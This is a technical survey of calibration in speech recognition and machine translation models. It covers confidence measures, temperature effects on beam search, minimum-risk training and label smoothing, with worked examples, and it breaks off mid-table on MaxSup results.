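*Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (Dinh and Niehues, 2025) compares the probabilities Whisper Large V3 assigns to tokens when it transcribes speech and when it translates it. In transcription, most chosen tokens had probabilities close to 1. In translation, the probabilities were much more spread out. At one point in a Vietnamese recording, the model divided most of its probability among a comma, "like" and "such as", all of which would have been reasonable. Dinh and Niehues then added up the probabilities of such leading alternatives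 and used the sum as the confidence in whichever one the model chose. For Vietnamese-to-English speech translation, this raised the correlation between confidence and an automatic quality score from 0.11 to 0.41.

Human labels also vary a lot. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, collected error labels for three models. In these labels, 34% of the tokens from mBART-50 are wrong, compared with 17% of those from NLLB and 5% of those from Aya23. Part of the difference must come from translation quality, but the labeling method also differed. The labels for mBART-50 and NLLB came from editors who rewrote the translations, while those for Aya23 came from annotators who only marked errors. An editor may change a phrase that an annotator would let pass.

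Six professional editors edited the same NLLB translations and often disagreed about what to change. When the researchers used one editor's changes to predict another's, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged only 0.41. This disagreement matters because a model with an average confidence of 0.90 is overconfident if 17% of its tokens are wrong but underconfident if 5% are. Anyone who reports calibration on generated translations should say who or what decided which tokens were wrong, and preferably use several annotators.

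### The same test on speech recognisers

Speech recognition suits this test better, because a recording usually has one correct transcript. In *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, Jia and Van hamme (2026) aligned the recogniser's transcripts with reference transcripts by edit distance. They excluded words the recogniser had missed, since these have no confidence score. Because most scores are close to 1, they set the bin boundaries according to the data. Their main recogniser combined an attention decoder with a second scorer that labels short slices of the audio. They fine-tuned it for the dinner-party recordings and used separate models for Dutch.

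| Test recordings | Token ECE (%) | Gap in the worst bin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English audiobooks | 1.75 | 20.04 |
| English read by volunteers, not used in training | 15.99 | 34.77 |
| English dinner-party conversation | 13.63 | 24.69 |
| Dutch speech | 1.46 | 73.05 |

The English model was well calibrated on average for audiobooks, the kind of speech it was trained on, but much worse calibrated on the volunteers' recordings, where its word error rate was 45.8%. An ECE measured on one kind of recording is therefore a poor guide to the ECE on another. In the Dutch row, the average calibration error is low even though one bin is very poorly calibrated. That bin can hold only a small share of the tokens, because it contributes so little to the average.

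Jia and Van hamme also explain why beam search produces underconfident tokens. A token ranked second at its step can't have a probability above 0.5, and one ranked third can't exceed 1/3. Beam search may still keep such a token because the words around it make the whole hypothesis likely, and the token is then often correct. The same mechanism could account for some of the underconfidence in *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, which also used beam search. To separate this effect from other underconfidence, a tester can record each token's rank along with its probability.

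In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) found that Whisper was more overconfident in heavy noise. They tested it on 400 sentences at 29 noise levels. Because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, they also counted the tokens that were wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.7. When the speech was 5 to 10 decibels louder than the noise, the ECE was 4.1% and these confident errors made up 5.0% of all tokens. When the speech was 5 to 18 decibels quieter than the noise, the ECE was 8.6% and confident errors made up 11.1% of tokens.

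As noise increased, Whisper's accuracy began to fall sharply while its calibration was still fairly stable, which means that its confidence at first fell along with its accuracy. The figures may make the model look better calibrated than it is, because the researchers first removed obviously hallucinated transcripts, some of which could have been full of confident errors.

### Whole outputs and sets of outputs

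Users often want to know whether a whole translation is right. The probability the model assigns to it is hard to interpret, because it shrinks with every added token. A 25-token translation has a probability of 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28 if each token has a probability of 0.95, and 0.07 if each has a probability of 0.90. Checking whether the output matches the reference exactly doesn't help much either, because such matches are rare.

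Ott and colleagues got around this by checking sets of translations. If a model's probabilities are right, the chance that the reference belongs to any given set equals the total probability the model assigns to that set. Their procedure had four steps:

1. For each source sentence, run beam search with a width of 200 and keep all 200 translations.
2. Add up their probabilities.
3. Check whether the reference is one of the 200.
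4. Group the sentences by total probability and compare each group's average with the share of references found.

If the sets for 1,000 sentences have total probabilities of about 0.3, about 300 of those sets should contain the reference translation. The English-to-French model Ott and colleagues tested came very close to this on both validation and test data.

However, the 200 translations accounted for only 22.4% of the model's probability on average. The test doesn't measure how the model distributes the other 77.6%, which could lie on good translations or on nonsense. Even 10,000 random samples per sentence covered only 24.9% of the probability. This low coverage doesn't prove the distribution is too spread out, because a long sentence may have a huge number of acceptable translations.

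Comparing the model with people gives better evidence. Ott and colleagues computed BLEU between pairs of human translations of the same sentence, and between pairs of random samples from the model. The human pairs scored 44.5 for English to French and 32.1 for English to German, while the model's pairs scored 28.6 and 24.2, so the model's translations differed from one another more than people's did. In another experiment, they planted copied source sentences in the training data, and the model also produced partial copies, which the data did not contain.

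A model can be overconfident about individual tokens while its distribution over whole sentences is too spread out, because a sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities. For example, suppose a sentence has 25 tokens. At 20 positions, every translator writes the same word. At the other five, 60% choose one word and 40% another, so there are 2⁵ = 32 human translations. Suppose a model gives each shared word a probability of 0.98. At the other five positions, it gives the more popular word 0.90 and the less popular one 0.08. At every position, the remaining 0.02 goes to words that no translator would use.

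The model's average confidence in its top word is (20 × 0.98 + 5 × 0.90) / 25 = 0.964, but its accuracy is (20 × 1 + 5 × 0.60) / 25 = 0.92, so it is overconfident. It also gives too much probability to its most likely translation, about 0.39, when only 0.6⁵ = 0.08 of translators would produce it. Yet the tail of its distribution is too heavy as well. The probability that all 25 words are suitable is only 0.98²⁵ = 0.60, so the other 40% goes to sentences that no translator would write.

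Ott and colleagues suspected that the spread in probability comes from the smoothness of neural networks, which can't easily give one sentence a high probability and a near-identical one zero. In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) object that Ott and colleagues don't report whether their models used label smoothing, which would spread the probability by design. With a smoothing strength of 0.1, a model that matched its targets would give the reference token a probability of about 0.9 at each step, so a 25-token reference sentence would get about 0.9²⁵, or 0.07.

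To test the effect of label smoothing, one study trained the same convolutional architecture with and without it and drew random translations from both models. The smoothed model's samples differed more from human translations in their word frequencies, and classifiers trained to tell machine translations from human ones recognised them more easily. A classifier that used only word counts couldn't distinguish the unsmoothed model's samples from human translations at all, although a stronger one based on a pretrained language model did better.

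The objection is good but not conclusive. Ott and colleagues give their loss as plain cross-entropy, which suggests that they used no smoothing, but they worked with ready-made models that may have been trained with it. Roberts and colleagues compared word frequencies, sentence lengths and classifier results, but not the share of probability that samples cover. Anyone repeating the coverage test should report the smoothing strength or, better, test models trained with and without smoothing.

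Kumar and Sarawagi used BLEU for another test of whole translations. They drew 100 random translations from the model and computed the BLEU of its chosen output against each of them. The average is the model's expected BLEU, and in a calibrated model it should match the BLEU against the real reference. For the five recurrent models, the average error was between 2.5 and 7.3 points.

For the transformer, the reported error between expected and actual BLEU was 98.8. Kumar and Sarawagi say that the model's samples were almost identical, which would push the expected BLEU towards 100, and they leave explaining why to later work. But the transformer's actual BLEU was about 28, so even an expected BLEU of 100 would give an error of only about 72. Near-identical samples are also hard to reconcile with a model that was slightly underconfident about its tokens. It is safer to disregard the figure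 until someone reproduces it.

Another approach correlates the model's confidence in a translation with the translation's quality. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) uses rank correlation and reports that going from 7 to 13 billion parameters improved the translations but barely changed the correlation. Rank correlation is useful for choosing which translations a person should check, but it can't detect overconfidence, because halving every confidence score would leave it unchanged.

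Recent work on language models groups outputs by meaning before checking calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues did this for open-ended questions, using a test similar to the set-level test, except that each set contains every wording of one answer. *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) argues that calibrating the probabilities of individual strings is hopeless, because there are infinitely many strings and many mean the same thing. For instance, if a model rates how harmful a text is from 1 to 5, "definitely a five" and "very harmful, so five" should count as one outcome. Translation has no such short list of outcomes, so it is harder to decide which wordings belong together.

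Tomov and colleagues also measured how much recalibration improved a model's final answers. The size of the improvement was mostly unrelated to the original ECE. Their tasks were ratings, classification and question answering, but the result is a reason for caution in translation and speech too, since a high ECE doesn't by itself show that miscalibration is making a model's outputs worse.

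## How to test whether sharp predictions are harming beam search

Making a model's predictions sharper or flatter can change the result of beam search, which compares the probabilities of whole hypotheses, but it never changes the result of greedy decoding. If a model is very confident at one early step, the beam can fill with near-duplicates that all have the same token at that step.

### How one confident step fills the beam

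Suppose a model has only two possible first tokens, *a* with probability 0.95 and *b* with 0.05. After *a* the model is undecided, and two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each at every later step. After *b* it is nearly certain, and one token has 0.99 and the other 0.01 at every later step. Without any pruning, the probabilities develop like this:

| Later steps | Hypotheses starting with *a* | Probability of each | Best hypothesis starting with *b* |
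|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.950 | 0.0500 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.475 | 0.0495 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.238 | 0.0490 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.119 | 0.0485 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.059 | 0.0480 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.030 | 0.0475 |

A beam of width 5 keeps the best hypothesis starting with *b* through the second later step. At the third, eight hypotheses starting with *a* have a probability of 0.119 each. Five of them fill the beam, so the best *b* hypothesis, at 0.049, is dropped. The five that remain differ only in choices between equally likely tokens.

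Two steps later *b* would have been ahead, with 0.048 against 0.030, so the search misses the most probable six-token output. The search would need a beam width of 17 to find that output, because 16 other candidates are still ahead of *b* at the fourth later step.

A temperature of 2 lowers the probability of *a* to 0.813 and raises that of *b* to 0.187. The even splits after *a* stay even, and the 0.99 after *b* becomes 0.909. Three steps later, *b* has 0.187 × 0.909³ = 0.140 and each continuation of *a* has 0.813 × 0.5³ = 0.102, so *b* now leads with the same model and beam width.

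### Why temperature can reorder hypotheses

Temperature never changes the order of the tokens that could follow one prefix, so it may seem odd that it can change which hypothesis wins. The reason is that the softmax normalises the probabilities separately at every step. With a temperature T, the new probability of token k is

p_T(k) = p(k)^(1/T) / Z, where Z = Σ_j p(j)^(1/T)

All the tokens after one prefix share the same Z, so their order stays the same. A whole hypothesis passes through many prefixes, and each has its own Z:

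log p_T(y) = (1/T) log p(y) − Σ_t log Z_t

A temperature above 1 works against hypotheses that pass through uncertain steps, because Z is larger at those steps. If Z were the same at every step, hypotheses of equal length would keep their order. At T = 2, Z is 1.41 for an even split and 1.09 for a split of 0.99 to 0.01. Over three steps, this divides the scores of the hypotheses starting with *a* by 2.83 and the score of the best one starting with *b* by only 1.31.

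A higher temperature can therefore improve the output in two ways. It may help the search find an output that was already more probable at T = 1, as with the six-token output above. It may also change which output is more probable. If the outputs had ended at the third later step, the *a* hypotheses would have been more probable at T = 1, and the higher temperature would have reversed that ranking. Comparing the probabilities of both outputs at T = 1 distinguishes the two cases. If the output found at the higher temperature is more probable at T = 1, the original search missed it.

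### Running the test

The test keeps the trained model fixed and changes only the decoding:

1. Decode a validation set at T = 1 with several beam widths, including 1.
2. Repeat this at temperatures on both sides of 1, for example 0.5, 1.3, 2 and 4, with the same rules for ending an output.
3. For each combination, record the WER or BLEU of the chosen outputs, their length, how different the hypotheses in the final beam are, and the score of the best hypothesis in the beam. Researchers call this last score the oracle score, because picking that hypothesis requires the reference.
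4. Choose a temperature and width on the validation set and confirm the result on other data.

The results at width 1 should be identical at every temperature, so any difference there indicates a mistake. If a higher temperature lowers the error rate at larger widths, sharp predictions were harming the search. If only the oracle score improves, better hypotheses are reaching the beam but the model still ranks them too low. If the hypotheses become more varied but the oracle score doesn't improve, the extra hypotheses are bad ones.

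Chorowski and Jaitly designed the temperature test to separate two possible effects of overconfidence. An overfitted model may choose the wrong next character more often, and its sharp probabilities may keep beam search from finding good transcripts or recovering from errors. Changing the temperature affects only the search, so a model can pass the test even if overfitting has made it less accurate.

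### Results from speech recognition

Chorowski and Jaitly ran this test in 2016 on their *Wall Street Journal* speech recogniser, which was trained with hard targets and decoded without a language model. They compared a softmax temperature of 1 with a sharper setting of 0.5 and flatter settings from 1.3 to 4. Greedy accuracy stayed the same because temperature doesn't change which token is most probable. With wider beams, transcripts improved as the temperature rose. Tuning the temperature did not help a network trained with label smoothing.

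High temperatures also caused text to go missing, which now accounted for most of the errors. The formula above explains why. Suppose 30 characters remain, each with a probability of 0.99, and the end token has the other 0.01 at every step. At T = 1, writing all 30 characters has a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.01 for stopping immediately. At T = 2 the figures are 0.057 and 0.091, so stopping immediately is more probable. Chorowski and Jaitly therefore allowed the end token only when its probability was close to that of the most probable token. Anyone repeating the test should apply such a rule at every temperature, so that its effect isn't mistaken for an effect of temperature.

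Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attention-Based End-to-End Speech Recognition on Voice Search*, found a larger benefit from raising the temperature. They trained encoder-decoder models on 3,000 hours of Mandarin voice commands to a television and measured the character error rate. At T = 1, the lowest rate they report is 4.78%, with a beam width of 30, and widening the beam further didn't help. At T = 2 and the same width, their two main models reached 4.05% and 3.58%. The higher temperature therefore lowered the error rate by 0.7 or 1.2 points, depending on which model the 4.78% belongs to. Temperatures above 2 didn't help further.

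Two other tests used transducers, speech recognisers that step through the recording and at each point output either a token or a blank. In *Minimum Bayes Risk Training of RNN-Transducer for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Weng, Yu and colleagues (2019) multiplied the scores by 0.8, equivalent to a temperature of 1.25. With a beam width of 8, the character error rate fell from 6.5% to 6.2% on read Mandarin and from 15.6% to 15.4% on spontaneous speech. They used only one width, so their result doesn't show whether the benefit depends on beam width.

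Guo, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient minimum word error rate training of RNN-Transducer …*, did vary the width. They tested an Amazon recogniser on about 16,000 voice commands and gave every word error rate relative to the rate at T = 1 and width 3:

| Beam width | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.978 | 0.962 | 1.6% |
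| 16 | 0.979 | 0.968 | 1.1% |

The benefit is small, but it is larger for the two wide beams than for the two narrow ones, as we would expect if flatter predictions help the search. The evidence from transducers is less direct. A transducer can produce the same text with blanks in different places, and the search adds the probabilities of these versions, so temperature can also affect the result by changing that sum.

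All four studies tested speech recognisers from 2016 to 2020 and found that somewhat flatter predictions helped, with a benefit ranging from about a point to almost nothing. This benefit may not carry over to translation, where Kumar and Sarawagi found that a single temperature fitted for calibration slightly lowered BLEU in most of their models.

### Balancing the model with a language model

The simplest way to combine a recogniser with a separate language model is to have beam search maximise

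log p(y | x) + λ log p_LM(y)

where λ is the weight of the language model. Chorowski and Jaitly found this weight hard to set, because any departure from the recogniser's first choice changed its score drastically.

For example, suppose the correct letter is "k", but the recogniser gives "c" a probability of 0.99 and "k" 0.005, a ratio of 198 to 1. With λ = 0.5, a typical value in their experiments, the language model can correct the mistake only if it gives the spelling with "k" more than 198² ≈ 39,000 times the probability of the spelling with "c". If the recogniser's probabilities were 0.6 and 0.3, any factor above 4 would be enough.

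Raising λ to 2 cuts the language model preference needed to outweigh the recogniser from 39,000:1 to 14:1. But where the recogniser favours the right letter by only 2:1, a language model preference of just 1.4:1 for a wrong letter is then enough to outweigh it. No single weight suits both cases. Flatter predictions bring the recogniser's scores closer together, which makes a workable compromise easier to find.

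Chorowski and Jaitly also considered another explanation, that adding a second language model might count the same knowledge twice, because a recogniser already learns some language modelling from its transcripts. To estimate what the recogniser had learned, they replaced the encoded audio with a constant vector. Without any sound, it was about as uncertain as if choosing among 6.5 equally likely characters. Subtracting this built-in language model during the search brought no consistent improvement, so double counting was probably not the main problem.

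They illustrate a different failure with one sentence from the validation set. The last column of this table adds the two scores with λ = 0.5:

| Transcript | Language model, log p_LM(y) | Recogniser, log p(y given x) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chase is nigeria's registrar and the society is … hired to count votes" (correct) | −108.5 | −34.5 | −88.8 |
| "in the society is … hired to count votes" | −64.6 | −19.9 | −52.2 |
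| "chase is nigeria's registrar" | −40.6 | −31.2 | −51.5 |
| "chase's nature is register" | −37.8 | −20.3 | −39.2 |
| (empty) | −3.5 | −12.5 | −14.3 |

A beam of width 100 found the second transcript, which lacks the beginning of the sentence. Beams wider than that can find the shorter transcripts. Narrow beams often avoid the problem only because they happen to prune these hypotheses early.

No positive λ can fix this, because the empty transcript has the highest score in both columns and the correct one has the lowest. The empty transcript would rank first even without a language model, since the recogniser alone gives it a probability about 3.6 billion times that of the correct transcript. Chorowski and Jaitly therefore added a reward for covering more of the recording. They don't say whether this network was trained with label smoothing, so the example is not evidence that overconfidence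 causes such failures.

### When a wider beam gives a worse answer

Miscalibration can also make a wider beam choose a worse output even when the better one stays in the beam. In an example from Kumar and Sarawagi, the correct output is "That's awesome". The model gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 and "It's" 0.4, although the right values would be 0.7 and 0.3. After "That's", "awesome" has 0.6, and after "It's", "ok" has 0.91. A beam of two therefore chooses "It's ok", with a total probability of 0.364, over "That's awesome", with 0.36. With the right values for the first word, "That's awesome" would have 0.42 and "It's ok" 0.273.

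Greedy decoding picks "That's" and then "awesome", with a total probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A beam of width 2 also keeps "It's" and finds "It's ok", which wins with a probability of 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.364. With the right probabilities for the first word, "That's awesome" would win by 0.42 to 0.273. The model ranked the first words correctly, but an error of 0.1 in their probabilities changed the result.

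The model's first prediction here is too flat, so raising the temperature makes things worse. If each step has only two possible words, a temperature of 2 widens the lead of "It's ok" over "That's awesome" to 0.34 against 0.30, while a temperature of 0.5 puts "That's awesome" ahead, 0.48 to 0.30. The test should therefore include temperatures below 1.

Kumar and Sarawagi argue that calibration errors explain why translation models often get worse as the beam gets wider. A wider beam keeps more prefixes whose scores may be too high, and one of these can overtake the best prefix. When they widened the beam from 10 to 80, their five recurrent models lost between 0.4 and 0.7 BLEU. After they recalibrated the models, the loss was smaller in four of the five. In one English-to-German model it shrank from 0.4 to 0.1, but in another it grew from 0.5 to 0.6.

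These results support a link between calibration and the damage from wide beams, but not a link specific to sharp predictions. The recalibration also corrected the probability of the end token, which could account for much of the improvement. The transformer lost the most BLEU, although it was the only underconfident model of the six. Its score fell by 1.2 when the beam widened from 4 to 12, or by 0.4 after recalibration. A drop in BLEU with wider beams therefore doesn't show that a model's predictions are too sharp.

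### Copied sentences in the training data

Ott and colleagues found another cause of the same symptom in 2018. In some pairs in translation data from the web, the source sentence is repeated in place of a translation. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of the pairs in two standard training sets were copies, counting any pair whose two sides shared at least half of their words.

In a small English-to-German dataset with no copied sentences, replacing a random 1% of the translations with their source sentences lowered BLEU by 3.3 points at a beam width of 20. Replacing 10% lowered BLEU by more than half at every beam width except 1.

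The first word of a copy is improbable because few training translations begin that way. But after about three copied words, the model assigns almost all its probability to continuing the copy. A narrow beam drops the copy at the first word, while a wide one keeps it, and the later words lower its probability so little that it can overtake the other candidates. In output from a model trained on ordinary English-to-French data, the share of copies rose from 2.6% with greedy decoding to 3.5% at beam width 20.

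This is the same pattern as in the example with *a* and *b*, where a higher temperature kept *b* in the beam despite its improbable start because its continuation was confident. That is an improvement if *b* is the correct transcript, but not if *b* is a useless copy of the source. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so only the error rate can show whether flattening the predictions helps.

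Ott and colleagues point out that beam search can return a copy of the source sentence even when neither the search nor the model is at fault. If 1% of the training targets are copies and a sentence has so many good translations that none has a probability above 0.5%, even a perfectly calibrated model would give the copy the highest probability.

When the log-probability of sampled translations was plotted against their BLEU scores, copies of the source sentence formed a cluster with high probability and very low BLEU. Anyone whose model gets worse with wide beams can make the same plot before blaming overconfidence. Filtering the training data and discarding finished hypotheses that share half or more of their words with the source together raised BLEU by 0.5 over the original model and removed most of the damage from wide beams.

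### How varied the hypotheses are

If the crowding argument is right, a sharper model will have less varied hypotheses in its beam. Researchers have often described a lack of variety in beams. Stahlberg notes that the hypotheses often differ by only one or two words, and Li and Jurafsky (2016), in *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation*, found that many differed only in punctuation or small changes in word form. But very few studies have measured this variety, and those described here don't compare the same model's beams at different levels of sharpness.

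Li and Jurafsky measured how varied a list of hypotheses is by dividing the number of different words in the list by the total number of words, a measure called distinct-1. Distinct-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. Counting distinct hypotheses is less informative, because two hypotheses count as distinct even if they differ only by a comma. For a list with "the green witch arrived" and "the green witch came", distinct-1 is 5/8, or 0.63. If the second hypothesis were "a sorceress in green came", it would be 8/9, or 0.89. Longer lists repeat more words, so the measure is only useful for comparing lists of similar size.

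Li and Jurafsky increased the variety of hypotheses without changing the model's probabilities. At each step, they ranked the possible continuations of each hypothesis and subtracted a penalty from the log-probability, once for the best continuation, twice for the second best, and so on. In the example with *a* and *b*, a penalty of 1 would keep *b* in the beam at the third later step. Four of its rivals would have an adjusted score of −3.13 and the other four −4.13, so *b* would take fifth place with −4.03. In their English-to-German system, the method raised distinct-1 from 0.54% to 0.95% and distinct-2 from 1.55% to 2.84%. These values are low because the lists were very long, averaging 2,500 hypotheses per sentence on the validation set.

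The oracle score measures whether the variety is useful. *E2E Segmentation in a Two-Pass Cascaded Encoder ASR Model* (2022) reports that merging hypotheses with the same recent tokens, which frees places in the beam for others, lowered the oracle WER by 25%, though the test covered only 15 long recordings. In *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026), the oracle WER of a speech recogniser fell from 4.44% with 16 hypotheses to 3.53% with 128, so the longer lists contained better transcripts. This recogniser labels slices of audio without a decoder that depends on its earlier output, and the lists came from random sampling. Its predictions were so peaked that for most recordings further sampling added nothing new.

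Ott and colleagues compared hypotheses with ten extra human translations for each of 500 English sentences. They matched each hypothesis to the most similar human translation and counted how many of the ten had at least one match:

| | Beam of 5 | Beam of 200 | 200 random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations matched | 1.9 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Average BLEU against the closest human translation | 65.7 | 56.4 | 39.1 |

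The random samples were more varied than the beam of the same size but much worse. Ott and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that the beam lacks variety because the model's distribution is too spread out. If a model gives some probability to every small variant of its most probable sentence, those variants can fill the beam before a truly different translation enters it. This is nearly the opposite of the overconfidence explanation, but both can be true. In the example with *a* and *b*, the beam fills up because the first step is sharp and the steps after *a* are flat.

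Roberts and colleagues measured variety across a whole test set, using one output per sentence. They compared beam search with random sampling at the same BLEU score of 16.2. When the reference contained "she", beam search produced it 4% of the time and sampling 35%. But they matched the scores by training the model used with beam search for only a third of a pass over the data, which may explain part of the gap. Label smoothing made little difference to the variety of beam search output, which is some evidence against sharpness as the main cause of the low variety. However, because the test used one output per sentence, it didn't measure the variety of the other hypotheses in the beam.

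### Variety in minimum-risk training

Variety among hypotheses matters most directly when the model trains on them. *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) describes a second training stage, also called minimum Bayes risk training, that lowers the expected number of word errors in a list of hypotheses. This improved a recogniser by up to 8.2%, and lists from beam search worked better than random samples.

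Guo and colleagues give the gradient of this loss with respect to the log-probability of hypothesis i:

P_i · (R_i − R̄)

P_i is hypothesis i's share of the list's total probability, R_i is its number of errors, and R̄ is the average number of errors, weighted by probability. Training raises the probability of hypotheses with fewer errors than average and lowers the probability of those with more. If all the hypotheses have the same number of errors, every gradient is zero, so the model learns nothing from that recording.

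Sharp probabilities weaken the training signal even when the hypotheses differ. Suppose one hypothesis has two errors and a 0.99 share of the probability, and the other has no errors and a 0.01 share. The weighted average is 1.98 errors, and the gradients are 0.02 and −0.02. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the gradients would be 0.48 and −0.48, about 24 times as large.

Weng, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Attention Based Sequence-to-Sequence Models …*, tried to get better lists by raising the temperature while the search generated them, a method they called softmax smoothing. *N-best softmax smoothing for minimum bayes risk training* (2023), a patent on the method, gives word error rates for minimum-risk training with and without it:

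| Training data | Test recordings | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | Switchboard | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| 300 hours | Full test set | 18.3% | 17.8% |
| 2,000 hours | Switchboard | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 2,000 hours | CallHome | 16.1% | 15.5% |

Switchboard and CallHome are collections of telephone conversations. The method helped in three of the four comparisons, by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Tencent America's reasoning, given in a follow-up filing under the same title, is that overconfident predictions produce too many similar hypotheses, which leaves too little variety for training. The results fit that explanation, but neither filing reports how similar the hypotheses were or their oracle error. The improvement could also come from better hypotheses in the lists rather than more varied ones. Computing distinct-2 and the oracle WER for lists generated with and without smoothing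 would help settle the question without further training.

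## How to smooth the training targets

Label smoothing acts during training by giving the model a target it can reach, whereas a higher temperature flattens the predictions of a model that has already learned to be too confident. Standard label smoothing takes a share α of the probability from the reference token and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary.

### The formula and the algorithm

With V tokens in the vocabulary, the smoothed target is

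q(k) = (1 − α) · [k is the reference] + α/V

The square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The reference token also gets an equal share of α, so its target is 1 − α + α/V. With α = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, "witch" has a target of 0.900003, and every other token has 0.000003, whether it is related, like "mage", or unrelated, like "aardvark". With a vocabulary of 30 characters, the values are 0.9033 and 0.0033. Some programs spread α over only the other V − 1 tokens, which leaves exactly 0.9 for the reference and makes almost no difference.

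A program doesn't have to build this list of targets. Putting q into the cross-entropy gives

L = (1 − α) · NLL + α · U, where U = −(1/V) Σ_k log p(k)

U is the average of −log p(k) over the whole vocabulary. It is lowest when all tokens are equally likely. One training step then goes as follows:

1. Run the decoder with teacher forcing and compute the log-probability of every token at every position.
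2. At each position, take the NLL of the reference token.
3. Average −log p(k) over the vocabulary to get U.
4. Combine the two as (1 − α) · NLL + α · U.
5. Set the result to zero at padding positions, add up the rest and divide by the number of real tokens.
6. Update the weights to lower L, and record the average NLL separately.

In the three-token example, where "witch", "mage" and "sorceress" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the NLL of "witch" is 0.41 and U is 1.41. With α = 0.1, the smoothed loss is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × 1.41 = 0.51.

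Anyone copying a smoothing value from a paper should check what its symbol means. Chorowski and Jaitly use β for the probability that stays on the correct token, so their settings of 0.95 and 0.9 correspond to α = 0.05 and α = 0.1. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, use β for the probability taken away from the correct token. Entering Chorowski and Jaitly's 0.9 in a program that expects α would train the correct token towards a probability of only 0.1.

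### Where the scores stop growing

The gradient on each score is still p(k) − q(k), because its derivation works for any target whose probabilities add up to one. Only q has changed. The next table returns to the vocabulary of 32,000 in which all the wrong tokens share one score, now with α = 0.1:

| Probability of the reference | Score gap | Loss, hard target | Loss, smoothed target | Smoothed gradient on the reference score |
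|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.4 | 0.69 | 1.73 | −0.40 |
| 0.9 | 12.6 | 0.11 | 1.36 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 15.0 | 0.010 | 1.51 | +0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 19.6 | 0.0001 | 1.96 | +0.10 |

The smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives the reference token a probability of about 0.9. Above that, the gradient with respect to the token's score is positive, so training lowers the score.

At the minimum, p equals q. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their scores, so the best gap between the reference and any other token is

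gap = log(q(reference) / q(other)) = log(1 + V(1 − α)/α)

For α = 0.1 this is log 288,001 ≈ 12.6 with 32,000 tokens and log 271 ≈ 5.6 with 30 characters.

The loss can't reach zero any more. When p equals q, the cross-entropy equals the entropy of the target itself, which for 32,000 tokens is

−0.900003 log 0.900003 + 31,999 × 0.000003125 × 12.68 ≈ 0.09 + 1.27 = 1.36

Most of this comes from the 31,999 tiny targets, each of which costs 12.68 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) per unit of probability. The floor depends on both α and the vocabulary:

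| α | Gap, 32,000 tokens | Loss floor, 32,000 tokens | Gap, 30 characters | Loss floor, 30 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 0.72 | 6.3 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 12.6 | 1.36 | 5.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 11.8 | 2.58 | 4.8 | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 11.2 | 3.72 | 4.3 | 1.58 |

Smoothed losses are therefore not comparable between runs with different smoothing strengths or vocabularies. Even within one run, the same smoothed loss can correspond to very different NLLs. With 32,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the smoothed loss is 1.51 whether the model gives the reference token a probability of 0.99 or 0.67, but the NLL is 0.01 in the first case and 0.40 in the second.

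The training program should therefore log the unsmoothed NLL, especially on validation data. Perplexity is the exponential of the NLL, and computing it from the smoothed loss gives a badly wrong value. For a model that matched its smoothed targets exactly, the perplexity would be 1.1, but the smoothed loss would give 3.9.

### When the model's first choice is wrong

The cross-entropy in terms of scores is log Σ_j exp(l_j) − Σ_k q(k) l_k. Subtracting the hard-target loss from the smoothed loss removes the first term and leaves

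added loss = α · (score of the reference − mean score)

For "witch", smoothing adds 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1 to the loss, raising it from 0.41 to 0.51. Smoothing therefore penalizes the model in proportion to how far the reference token's score is above the average score.

That makes sense when the model is right and too confident. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, object to what it does when the model is wrong. Suppose the reference is "mage" but "witch" still has the highest score. The penalty then pushes down the score of "mage", which is already too low, and slightly raises the score of "witch". Zhou and colleagues call part of this effect error amplification. Their replacement, MaxSup, penalises the highest score instead of the reference score:

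added loss = α · (highest score − mean score)

When the reference has the highest score, the two penalties are identical. In the "mage" example, with α = 0.1, the full gradients are:

| | witch | mage (reference) | sorceress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard target | +0.665 | −0.755 | +0.090 |
| Label smoothing | +0.632 | −0.689 | +0.057 |
| MaxSup | +0.732 | −0.789 | +0.057 |

Training moves scores against the gradient, so all three methods raise the score of "mage" and lower the score of "witch". Label smoothing makes this correction about 5% to 9% weaker, and MaxSup makes it stronger. At the usual strengths, smoothing can't reverse the correction. If a wrong token has the highest score, its probability is at least 1/V, which is above its target of α/V, so training still lowers its score. A reference token in second place has a probability of at most 0.5, which is below its target of about 0.9,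 so training still raises its score.

To find out how much the effect matters, Zhou and colleagues trained an image transformer on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They split the smoothing penalty into the part that compares the reference with lower scores and the part that compares it with higher ones:

| Added to the hard-target loss | Accuracy (%) |
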